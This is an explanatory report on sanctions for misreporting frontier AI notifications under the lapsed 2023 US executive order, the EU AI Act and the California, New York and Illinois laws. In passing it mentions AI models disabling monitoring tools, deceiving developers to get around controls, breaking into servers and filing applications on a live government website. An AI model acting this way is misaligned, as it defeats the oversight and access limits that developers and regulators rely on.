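# Penalties for false, late or missing frontier AI notifications

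## What must a frontier AI developer report, and how can a report fail?

A frontier AI notification is any statement, report or filing about a highly capable AI model that a law requires the model's developer to send to a government or to publish. Some notifications announce a large training run. Others describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what the tests found, or what went wrong in an accident. The United States imposed a duty to notify by executive order in October 2023 and dropped it in January 2025, while the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written their own versions into law. Each regime has sanctions for misreporting, which means notifications that are false, incomplete, late or never sent. Under the laws now in force, maximum penalties range from $1 million per violation in California to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever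 is higher, in the EU. Some developers earn billions of dollars a quarter, so it is unclear whether penalties of this size make them report honestly.

### Which models count

A frontier AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using trillions of words of text and other data, until the model can write, program or answer questions. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations. Later rounds of training on the same model count towards the total.

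New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow California's law closely, often word for word, and use the same figure. All three states reserve their heavier duties for the "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

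The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model above this threshold is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the EU's class for the most capable models. The provider (the Act's term for the developer that puts a model on the EU market) can argue against the presumption, and the European Commission can use other criteria to place a model below the threshold in the class.

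Neither figure measures danger. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Its merit is that a developer can estimate it, and can do so before training starts. One method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the share of that peak which the chips actually reach. The other method works from the model's design. For large language models of the common "dense" type,

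C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out the corrections.

Suppose a company trains a model of 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The design formula gives 6 × 10^25 operations. The company uses 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second (the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100), and reaches 40% of that peak. After 90 days, the hardware formula gives about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. The run passes the EU threshold around day 15 and would need about 146 days to pass the American one. The company must therefore notify the Commission if it intends to sell the model in Europe, but this model alone does not require it to report anything to the three states.

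Counting compute also involves judgement. The European Commission expects providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples that the developer discarded. It excludes safety testing and the training of a larger "parent" model whose skills the developer transfers to a smaller one. Estimates may be off by 30%, so a provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 could actually use 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission also expects providers to monitor the actual run, and until that monitoring reveals the overshoot, the provider has arguably done nothing wrong.

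The state laws specify no counting method or error margin. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions each year, whether outside parties could verify which developers are covered. The legislature evidently doubted that they could do this easily.

### Why governments depend on developers

Outsiders can see little of a training run beyond a building that uses a lot of electricity. The people who know the model's size, the length of the run and the safety test results work for the company. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so the most capable model at a given moment may be one that no outsider has seen.

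When the US Commerce Department proposed reporting rules in September 2024, it said in its Federal Register (2024) notice that the government needed to know how many companies were building frontier models or had the hardware to do so, how they tested the models, and how well they protected them from attack. The department also sought the results of red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour in areas such as biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

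California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the resulting approach as a bargain. The state trusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. This approach depends heavily on accurate disclosures. A government that relies on a false disclosure may be worse off than a government with none, because it thinks it has checked the company's safeguards.

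### Who must notify, of what, and when

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three state laws, found that the laws' thresholds are materially identical. Their deadlines and starting dates differ.

| Regime | Who must notify | What | To whom | By when | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order (US) | Companies developing or planning powerful "dual-use" models; holders of large computing clusters | Current and planned training, protection of weights, red-team results; location and power of clusters | Commerce Department | One survey in January 2024; quarterly under a proposed rule | No, revoked January 20, 2025 |
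| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Notice that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold | European Commission | Without delay, two weeks at most | Yes, since August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act | The same providers | Serious incidents and corrective measures | The Commission's AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | Yes, since August 2, 2025 |
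| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework | The public | Standing duty; material changes within 30 days | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Transparency report on a new model | The public | At or before release | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Yes |
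| California, SB 53 | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Framework, transparency report and internal-use summaries | The public; summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but the office must agree to any other summary schedule | No, from January 1, 2027 |
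| New York, RAISE Act | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The same office; a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No, from January 1, 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Disclosure statement on the company | The same office | Before operating in the state; renewal every two years | No, from January 1, 2027 |
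| Illinois Act | As in California | Transparency report and internal-use summaries | The public; summaries to the state emergency management agency | As in California, but the agency must agree to any other summary schedule | No, from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Act | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The agency and the attorney general; a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No, from January 1, 2027 |
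| Illinois Act | Large frontier developers | Disclosure statement on the company | The agency | Before operating in the state; yearly renewal | No, from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework and independent audit report | The public; audit report also to the agency and the attorney general | Audit yearly, with publication within 30 days of receipt | No, from January 1, 2028 |

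Only the EU's and California's duties currently apply. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July.

The 2023 order and the AI Act both provide for notice of a training run. Under the order, the Commerce Department collected answers through a mandatory survey issued on January 26, 2024. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the department's proposed rule would have required quarterly reports covering the next six months for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded the order, and no compulsory federal notice has replaced it. The Congressional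 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme under a June 2026 order, in which companies may give the government 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it.

In the EU, the two weeks start when the provider knows that its model will cross the threshold, which can be before the model does so. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins and to notify if the estimate is over the threshold. The notification needs only a compute figure to two significant digits and an account of how the provider reached it. The consolidated law of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, keeps the two-week limit. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply,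 and the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Accidents have a separate reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not consider filing a report an admission of wrongdoing.

The state laws do not require advance notice of a training run. A company could complete a run of 10^27 operations in California without telling the state. It must, however, publish a safety framework, publish a report when it releases the model, send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments, and report incidents. The assessments cover "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A summary may well alert the state to an unreleased model, but only after the company has assessed the model's internal use.

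In New York and Illinois, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement before it may "develop" a frontier model in the state. The statutes require the statement to give the company's names, offices, owners and contact persons, but nothing about a model or training run. New York's office can add further reporting requirements by regulation.

The incident deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident (in brief, serious harm from a model, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls). In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly has a better excuse for reporting late under California's wording.

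### False, late and missing reports

A company would make a false statement if, for example, its testers found that a model in internal use disabled a monitoring tool in 14 of 200 trials, and the company reported zero in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The state laws cover false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk if the error is material, meaning large enough to matter. All three states do, however, let developers black out trade secrets and security details in published documents if they explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

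An accurate report can still fail because it is late. Suppose a company discovers on March 1 that it has lost control of one of its frontier models and that the model has injured someone. No further danger is imminent, and the company reports the incident on March 20. California's deadline was March 16. If the company had the relevant facts on March 1, the deadlines in New York and Illinois would have been March 4.

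A report is missing if the developer never submits it, as when a company plans a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations for a model it will sell in Europe and does not notify the Commission. This failure leaves the least evidence, since there is no document to check against the facts. It may also begin with an error that outsiders can't see, such as a spreadsheet that omits the synthetic data and keeps the total under the threshold. An incomplete notification can count as false if the gap misleads, or as missing if what was submitted falls short of the document the law requires.

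### Kinds of sanction and degrees of fault

A criminal penalty requires a conviction, for which the prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. The sentence may be a fine or, for a person, prison. A regulator imposes an administrative fine by its own decision, which the company can then challenge in court. The Commission's fines on AI providers are of this kind. A civil penalty is money that a court orders a firm to pay the state without a conviction, usually on the lower standard of "more likely than not". In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for it. The New York and Illinois acts also use "civil penalty" for sums that an agency may levy itself, after notice and a hearing, over a missing or false disclosure statement, though these are in effect administrative fines. An injunction, which need not involve money, is a court order to file the report or to stop making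 the statement. Disobeying it is contempt of court.

Fault is the state of mind that the government has to prove. If a summary understates the number of failed safety tests, under strict liability the government only has to prove that the number is wrong. Under a negligence standard, it must also show that a reasonably careful company would have caught the error. For an intentional false statement, it must show that someone knew the number was wrong. The standard for a "wilful" violation is usually higher still. In American criminal law, "wilful" generally means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, though courts in civil cases often accept recklessness.

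SB 53 mixes these standards. Its ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a developer can still be penalized for an honest but careless false statement, which comes close to a negligence standard. SB 53 has no such exemption for a missing report, although the duty to report an incident begins only once the developer has discovered it. The more fault the government must prove, the more evidence it needs from inside the company. To show that a firm knew its number was wrong, the government needs emails, test logs or a witness.

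## What sanctions stood behind the 2023 US executive order?

The 2023 order, an instruction from President Biden to his own officials, set no fine or prison term for a developer that failed to report. The companies' duty to report came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the order invoked. That Act made it a crime to deliberately refuse to report, and lying in a report was a crime under the general federal criminal code.

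### From the order to the company

Only Congress can create a federal crime, although it can let the president or an agency decide exactly what people must do. Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) therefore directed the Secretary of Commerce to use powers that Congress had already granted. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that the secretary had 90 days to require ongoing reports from companies that were developing "dual-use" models or showed an intent to. These are broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security. The department issued its mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline.

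The survey came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls. Its legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4555 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*). Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate to administering or enforcing the Act. In 2003, Congress added a sentence confirming that the president can use this power to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data.

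A developer thus had no duty to report until the bureau asked it to. If the bureau had overlooked a company training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the company could have stayed silent without breaking the law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule of September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, would have closed this gap. It would have added AI to the bureau's existing regulations on industrial surveys. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) traces the rule through the order to the same Act. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, "covered U.S. persons" would also have had to answer the bureau's questions after each quarterly report. Companies would have had to decide for themselves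 whether the rule covered them, and missing a quarterly date would have been a violation even if the bureau did not know the company existed.

### Refusing to report

Under section 705(c), a person who wilfully fails to provide a required report commits a crime. The maximum punishment in the text is a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Congress last changed the fine in 1992, when it raised it from $1,000.

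A court could impose a fine of more than $10,000. A general sentencing statute, 18 U.S.C. 3571, sets maximum fines for federal crimes according to their seriousness. If its maximum is higher than the one in the law that creates the crime, the higher maximum applies unless that law expressly opts out, and section 705 does not. An offence with a maximum of one year in prison is a Class A misdemeanor, for which section 3571 allows a fine of up to $100,000 for a person and $200,000 for an organisation.

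An executive who decides to ignore the survey therefore risks prison. The company can be convicted too, because American law generally holds a corporation responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit.

The hard part for a prosecutor would be proving that someone "wilfully" failed to reply. Suppose a laboratory's policy director reads the survey letter, emails a colleague that the company will not answer, and ignores two reminders. The email and reminders would be good evidence that the director knew the law required a reply. If the letter went to an employee who had left, and nobody opened it, there would be no crime. Even a strong case would have needed the Justice Department's support, because the Act puts all litigation under the attorney general's control.

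The government could also ask a federal court to order the company to report. Under section 706 of the Act, the government must show that the company has violated the Act or is about to; the section does not mention intent. A company that disobeyed the order would be in contempt, and the court could fine it for each day until it reported. Section 705's limits do not apply to these fines. At $100,000 a day, for example, a company that refused for 30 days would owe $3 million, or 15 times the ordinary maximum for the misdemeanor. For a rich company that refused openly, contempt fines were probably a more serious financial threat than the misdemeanor fine.

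### Lying in a report

Section 705 does not make false statements a separate offence. The main law on them is 18 U.S.C. 1001, which covers statements to the federal government in general. Federal prosecutors have used it against false reports in other industries. They must prove that the defendant knowingly and wilfully made a materially false statement about a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, but the statement need not be under oath.

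A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence an official decision, or could influence one, even if it does not. Suppose a company told the bureau that its largest planned training run was 8 × 10^25 operations, while the plan its board had approved said 3 × 10^26. The false figure would put the company below the order's threshold of 10^26, so it would be material even if an official already knew the truth. If an engineer had typed the wrong exponent by accident and nobody had noticed, the statement would still be false, but it would not be a crime.

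Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". Courts have generally required that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact, and a question in a compulsory survey can create that duty. A company that listed nine safety tests but deliberately hid a tenth, in which the model had helped design a pathogen, could therefore be guilty even if everything it wrote about the other nine was true.

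The offence is a felony with a maximum of five years in prison, or eight in cases involving terrorism. Under section 3571, the ordinary maximum fine is $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation. These limits apply to each count, and prosecutors can charge separate false statements as separate counts.

Section 3571 sets an alternative maximum fine of twice the gain from the offence or twice the loss to others, whichever is greater. If a lie earned a company $300 million, the fine could reach $600 million. But the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum fine, so prosecutors would have to prove the gain or loss to a jury. A judge may decline to use the alternative maximum if calculating it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

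Under the 2023 order, a company might have gained little from a false report, leaving little to double. The order did not require companies to obtain approval, so the government could not block or delay a model because of an honest report. A company that lied might have avoided embarrassment or awkward questions, but a prosecutor would have struggled to put a dollar figure on either. It would also have been hard to show that the false report, rather than the model itself, caused a large loss to others. In most cases, the realistic maximum fine for the company was probably $500,000 per count.

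### Which failures the law covered

The table applies these rules to a company's response to the compulsory survey of January 2024.

| What the company did | Crime under section 705? | Crime under section 1001? | Could a court order help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately ignored the survey | Yes | Usually not | Yes, to compel an answer |
| Deliberately answered late | Yes | No | Only until the answer arrived |
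| Answered late through an oversight | No | No | Only until the answer arrived |
| Knowingly gave a false figure | Arguably, as it withheld the required information | Yes, if material | Yes, to compel a correct answer |
| Gave a wrong figure by honest mistake | No | No | Yes, if it would not correct the figure |
| Carelessly left out a test | No | No | Yes, if it would not supply the result |

An innocent or careless late report was not a crime under either provision, because section 705 punishes only wilful failure and section 1001 punishes only deliberate falsehood or concealment. Section 705 also did not let the bureau impose administrative fines. The bureau could send a reminder, ask for a court order or refer the case for prosecution. A prosecutor with limited time would be unlikely to bring a misdemeanor case over a late survey, so an ordinary delay probably led only to a reminder.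 The reminder mattered legally because a company that ignored it could no longer easily claim an oversight.

### Could the Defense Production Act carry this duty?

Critics doubted that the Act authorised the AI reports at all. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that parts of the order were "a significant overreach" of the president's statutory power. It relied on the Act's definition of "national defense" and on past practice, since earlier administrations had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises. Red-team results differ because testing whether a chatbot can assist a bioterrorist does not address a shortage. Grabow (2026) has since made a broader complaint in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, arguing that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool of economic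 intervention.

The reply is that Congress made the Act broad. In testimony to the House in June 2025, Levin (2025) listed a wider definition of national defense among the changes Congress had made over the years. Section 705 also lets the president decide what information is necessary or appropriate, and the 2003 sentence expressly allows industry studies. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposed rule, it tied the reports to national defense by pointing to cyberattacks on AI models and their misuse by foreign adversaries.

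The government's case was stronger for the survey than for the rule. A survey of which companies can build frontier models, and with what hardware, looks like an industry study. It also burdens companies less than the Act's better-known powers, which let the president make a manufacturer fill defence orders before its other orders. A permanent duty to report the results of biological-weapons tests every quarter looks more like safety regulation. Courts would have decided the question themselves, because they have not deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

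A company that wilfully refused to report could have defended itself by arguing that the demand was unlawful. That argument would not have excused a lie, because the Supreme Court held in *Bryson v. United States* (1969) that a person may challenge the government's right to ask a question but may not answer it falsely. President Trump revoked the order before any court had decided whether the demand was lawful.

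### What remained after January 2025

The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports. By then, the bureau had sent out its survey, which the department described as a pilot for the rule. The answers are not public. Section 705(d) bans publication of information that a company asked to keep confidential, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. The statutory text sets the same maximum penalty, a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, for an official who wilfully breaks this ban and a company employee who wilfully refuses to report.

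Companies that answered the survey falsely can still be prosecuted. Under section 706, the end of an order issued under the Act does not bar prosecution for an offence committed while the order was in force. The usual time limit for federal crimes is five years, so prosecutors could bring charges until February 2029 for a false answer given in February 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), never took effect. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and a tracker still lists it as a proposed rule. No company ever owed a quarterly report under it, so none could be punished for missing one.

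Section 705 is still law, but only through short-term extensions. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records a lapse in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the annual defence bill of December 2025 moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending act then moved it to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that act on September 2, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

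It is unclear whether the president's power to demand information would survive another lapse of the Act. Section 705 grants the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". However, the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* covers the part of the Act that contains section 705 and does not list that section among its exceptions. A company that received a survey after a lapse could therefore argue that the power had expired.

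Until then, the government could send AI developers a new compulsory survey without new legislation. The survey power is still in use. In November 2026, the Department of War and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers that use 3D printing and related methods, Newsroom America reported. The obstacle to a new AI survey is presidential policy.

### The federal position in December 2026

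No federal law requires a company to notify the government of a frontier training run, its safety test results or an AI incident as such. President Trump's June 2026 order, which set up the voluntary review scheme, explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

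The administration's language became firmer in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, but these are voluntary.

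The word "must" has little legal force here. A White House task force cannot create a crime by announcement, just as President Biden could not create one by executive order. To make the demand binding, the administration would have to connect it to a statute, and section 705 is an obvious candidate. The administration can also put pressure on developers in other ways. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and a company that fears such treatment may report incidents even if no law requires it to.

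Congress has not filled the gap. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill introduced on June 25 that would make developers report dangerous capabilities. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 17, including one with duties on incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor. A December 2025 White House order directed officials to identify state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, including some that compel disclosure (White House, 2025).

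### Voluntary reports and false statements

Section 1001 still applies to what developers tell federal agencies, whether or not the agency could have compelled the statement. Suppose a company joins the voluntary review and tells the National Security Agency that its model failed to break into any of 50 test networks, when its own logs show 11 successes. The person who made the statement could face up to five years in prison if they knew the true number and knew that lying about it was unlawful. The law also covers an incident report like Anthropic's, but it does not normally cover a report sent only to a state government.

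But a company that refuses to take part commits no offence, and one that takes part can usually decline to answer a question. The concealment offence is also weaker here, because a voluntary scheme may create no duty to disclose. The company in the example could lawfully have withheld all its test results. If it reported only the 39 failures, its liability would depend on whether its wording falsely implied that no tests had succeeded. A cautious lawyer might well advise a company with bad results to say as little as possible.

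## How can the European Union fine a developer for misreporting?

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can impose a large fine on a company for a false report without a prosecutor or jury. It has to prove only negligence, not intent. The fine applies to the company that provides the model, not to the employee who signed the report. Unlike the American criminal provisions, the Act does not provide for prison sentences.

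The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 101 of the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine these providers since August 2, 2026.

### Duties that a developer can breach

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission of a model over the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for evaluations and fines, starts such periods on the next working day, so the developer has slightly longer than two weeks. If a company approves a training plan on Friday, March 5, 2027, and the plan will take its model over the threshold, the two weeks start on Monday, March 8 and end on Monday, March 22. A notice sent on April 12 would be three weeks late.

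If a company does not report that its model belongs in the systemic-risk class, the Commission may still place it there under Article 52 once it learns of the model. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt this designation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The designation confirms that the company already had to assess risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, but it is not a penalty.

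Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The law firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. If a model breaks into a company's servers and copies files without damaging anything, it is unclear whether the developer must report it.

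Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep, and further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for misleading answers. Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The company can probably refuse to admit an infringement. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to make such an admission. Under that test, the Commission could require a company to say how many outside networks its model entered, but not whether the company breached Article 55.

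If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission or its appointed experts test the model. The provider must give them access, which can include the source code, the weights and the servers that run the model. Under the Commission's procedural regulation, the provider may also have to switch off logs that would record what the testers do, which makes it harder for the provider to adapt the model to the tests.

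### What Article 101 allows

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the ceiling as follows, where T is the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

maximum fine = the higher of 3% × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum of €15 million applies, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of its turnover. For the largest developers, 3% of turnover comes to hundreds of millions of euros or more.

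The Commission may impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently did one of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act (the "infringement ground");
- failed to comply with an Article 91 request, or supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" (the "information ground");
- failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

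Article 101 does not list the "relevant provisions", but they almost certainly include Articles 52 and 55, because both impose duties on providers of these models. A late or missing notice therefore comes under the infringement ground.

The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted negligence in the AI Act. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), which concerned data-protection fines, it held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. The regulator did not have to show that the company or its management actually knew. If the same test applies here, a developer could be fined for leaving synthetic data out of its spreadsheet and therefore failing to report a model. The Commission's guidelines tell providers to count such data, so a large developer could hardly claim that it did not know. It would have a better defence if it had counted carefully and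 its estimate was within the 30% margin of error that the guidelines accept.

Article 101 gives no formula for setting a fine below the ceiling. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be both proportionate and "dissuasive". A notice that arrives three weeks late and changes nothing would probably draw a far smaller fine than a false answer that kept a dangerous model on sale for a year. The article also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in other EU laws are daily sums that accumulate until a company obeys, but it authorises only fines. A company that refuses to answer therefore does not automatically owe more each day.

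Most other businesses under the Act, such as firms that sell AI software for hiring, come under Article 99, which national authorities enforce. The maximum fine for giving misleading information in reply to an authority's request is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. For breaching most other duties, it is 3% or €15 million. The higher figure applies, or the lower one for smaller firms. The maximum fine for lying to hide a breach is therefore between a third and a half of the maximum for the breach, depending on the firm's size and turnover. For providers of general-purpose models, Article 101 sets the same maximum for both.

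It is less clear whether the two fines can be added together. In competition law, the EU courts apply the ceiling separately to each infringement. If they do the same here, a developer that hides a breach could face up to 6% in total. But if a single 3% ceiling covers both infringements, a developer already facing the maximum fine for a breach could not be fined more for lying about it.

### False statements that the Commission did not request

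A false answer to an Article 91 request clearly falls under the information ground. The outcome is much less clear if a developer volunteers false information or includes it in a filing the Commission did not request.

On a broad reading, the words "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in Article 101 stand alone and cover anything a provider tells the Commission. Article 99 supports this reading because its rule on misleading information applies only to replies to a request, a limit that Article 101 does not repeat.

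On a narrow reading, the whole ground for fines concerns only replies to Article 91 requests. In those requests, the European Commission must warn the company about fines for misleading answers, and the Act requires no such warning for other filings. The Commission's non-binding summary of Article 101 refers to "requested information or documents". By contrast, the EU's merger rules explicitly name notifications, and the Commission has fined companies under those rules for misleading filings. Courts also tend to interpret penalties strictly, because a company should be able to foresee what the law punishes. The narrow reading therefore seems more likely to prevail, though no court has ruled on it.

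The infringement ground covers some false reports that the Commission did not request. Article 55 requires a provider to report "relevant information" about a serious incident, so a company that reports one compromised network when its logs show four can be fined. Article 52 covers less misreporting because it requires only the information that demonstrates that the model meets the threshold. A notice that gives 2 × 10^25 operations instead of the true 6 × 10^25 still demonstrates this.

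| What the developer does | Infringement ground | Information ground |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no Article 52 notice | Yes | No |
| Understates the compute in a notice, but stays above the threshold | Doubtful | Only on the broad reading |
| Invents evidence to argue that its model poses no systemic risk | Doubtful, as making the argument is optional | Only on the broad reading |
| Leaves a serious incident unreported, or falsifies the report | Yes | For a false report, on the broad reading |
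| Gives a false answer to an Article 91 request | Not needed | Yes |
| Voluntarily gives the AI Office a false test summary | Only if it conceals another breach | Only on the broad reading |
| Publishes the false summary on its website | Only if it conceals another breach | Probably not |

The Commission can usually avoid the problem by sending an Article 91 request asking the company to confirm its statement. If the company repeats the false statement, the information ground applies on either reading. If the company corrects it, the original false statement may go unpunished.

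### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and explains how a provider can meet its duties under the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets them.

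The safety and security chapter sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". The deadline for the initial report runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved in the incident. It is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights rules. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

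The Act's definition of a serious incident does not include cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory may promise more than the law requires. The Commission cannot fine a signatory just for breaking this promise, because Article 101 covers breaches of the Act, not of the Code. If a model caused a death and the signatory took 40 days to report it, the Commission would rely on Article 55. It could cite the Code's ten-day limit as evidence that the delay was "undue", and the company would struggle to argue that a deadline it had accepted was unreasonable. A non-signatory could argue more freely that it needed 40 days to investigate.

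Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before or around its release, though the Act itself does not require one. If the report is false, the EU can fine the developer only if the ground for fining incorrect information is read broadly enough to cover the report, or if the falsehood hides a breach of Article 55, which requires the developer to test the model and reduce its risks.

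Signing the Code may still reduce a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines describe them as a possible mitigating factor. According to the guidelines, companies that have not signed may also receive more requests for information and access. They would then make more of their statements in formal replies, where the penalty for misleading the Commission is clearest.

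### From suspicion to fine

The European Commission can request information, test a model or demand changes before it formally opens proceedings. If it intends to impose a fine, it must first send the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It may see the evidence against it, but only named outside lawyers and experts may see some confidential documents. The Commission's procedural regulation requires the reply to be "correct, complete and not misleading". The regulation sets no fine for breaching this duty, so to punish a false reply the Commission would again have to rely on the broad reading of the information ground.

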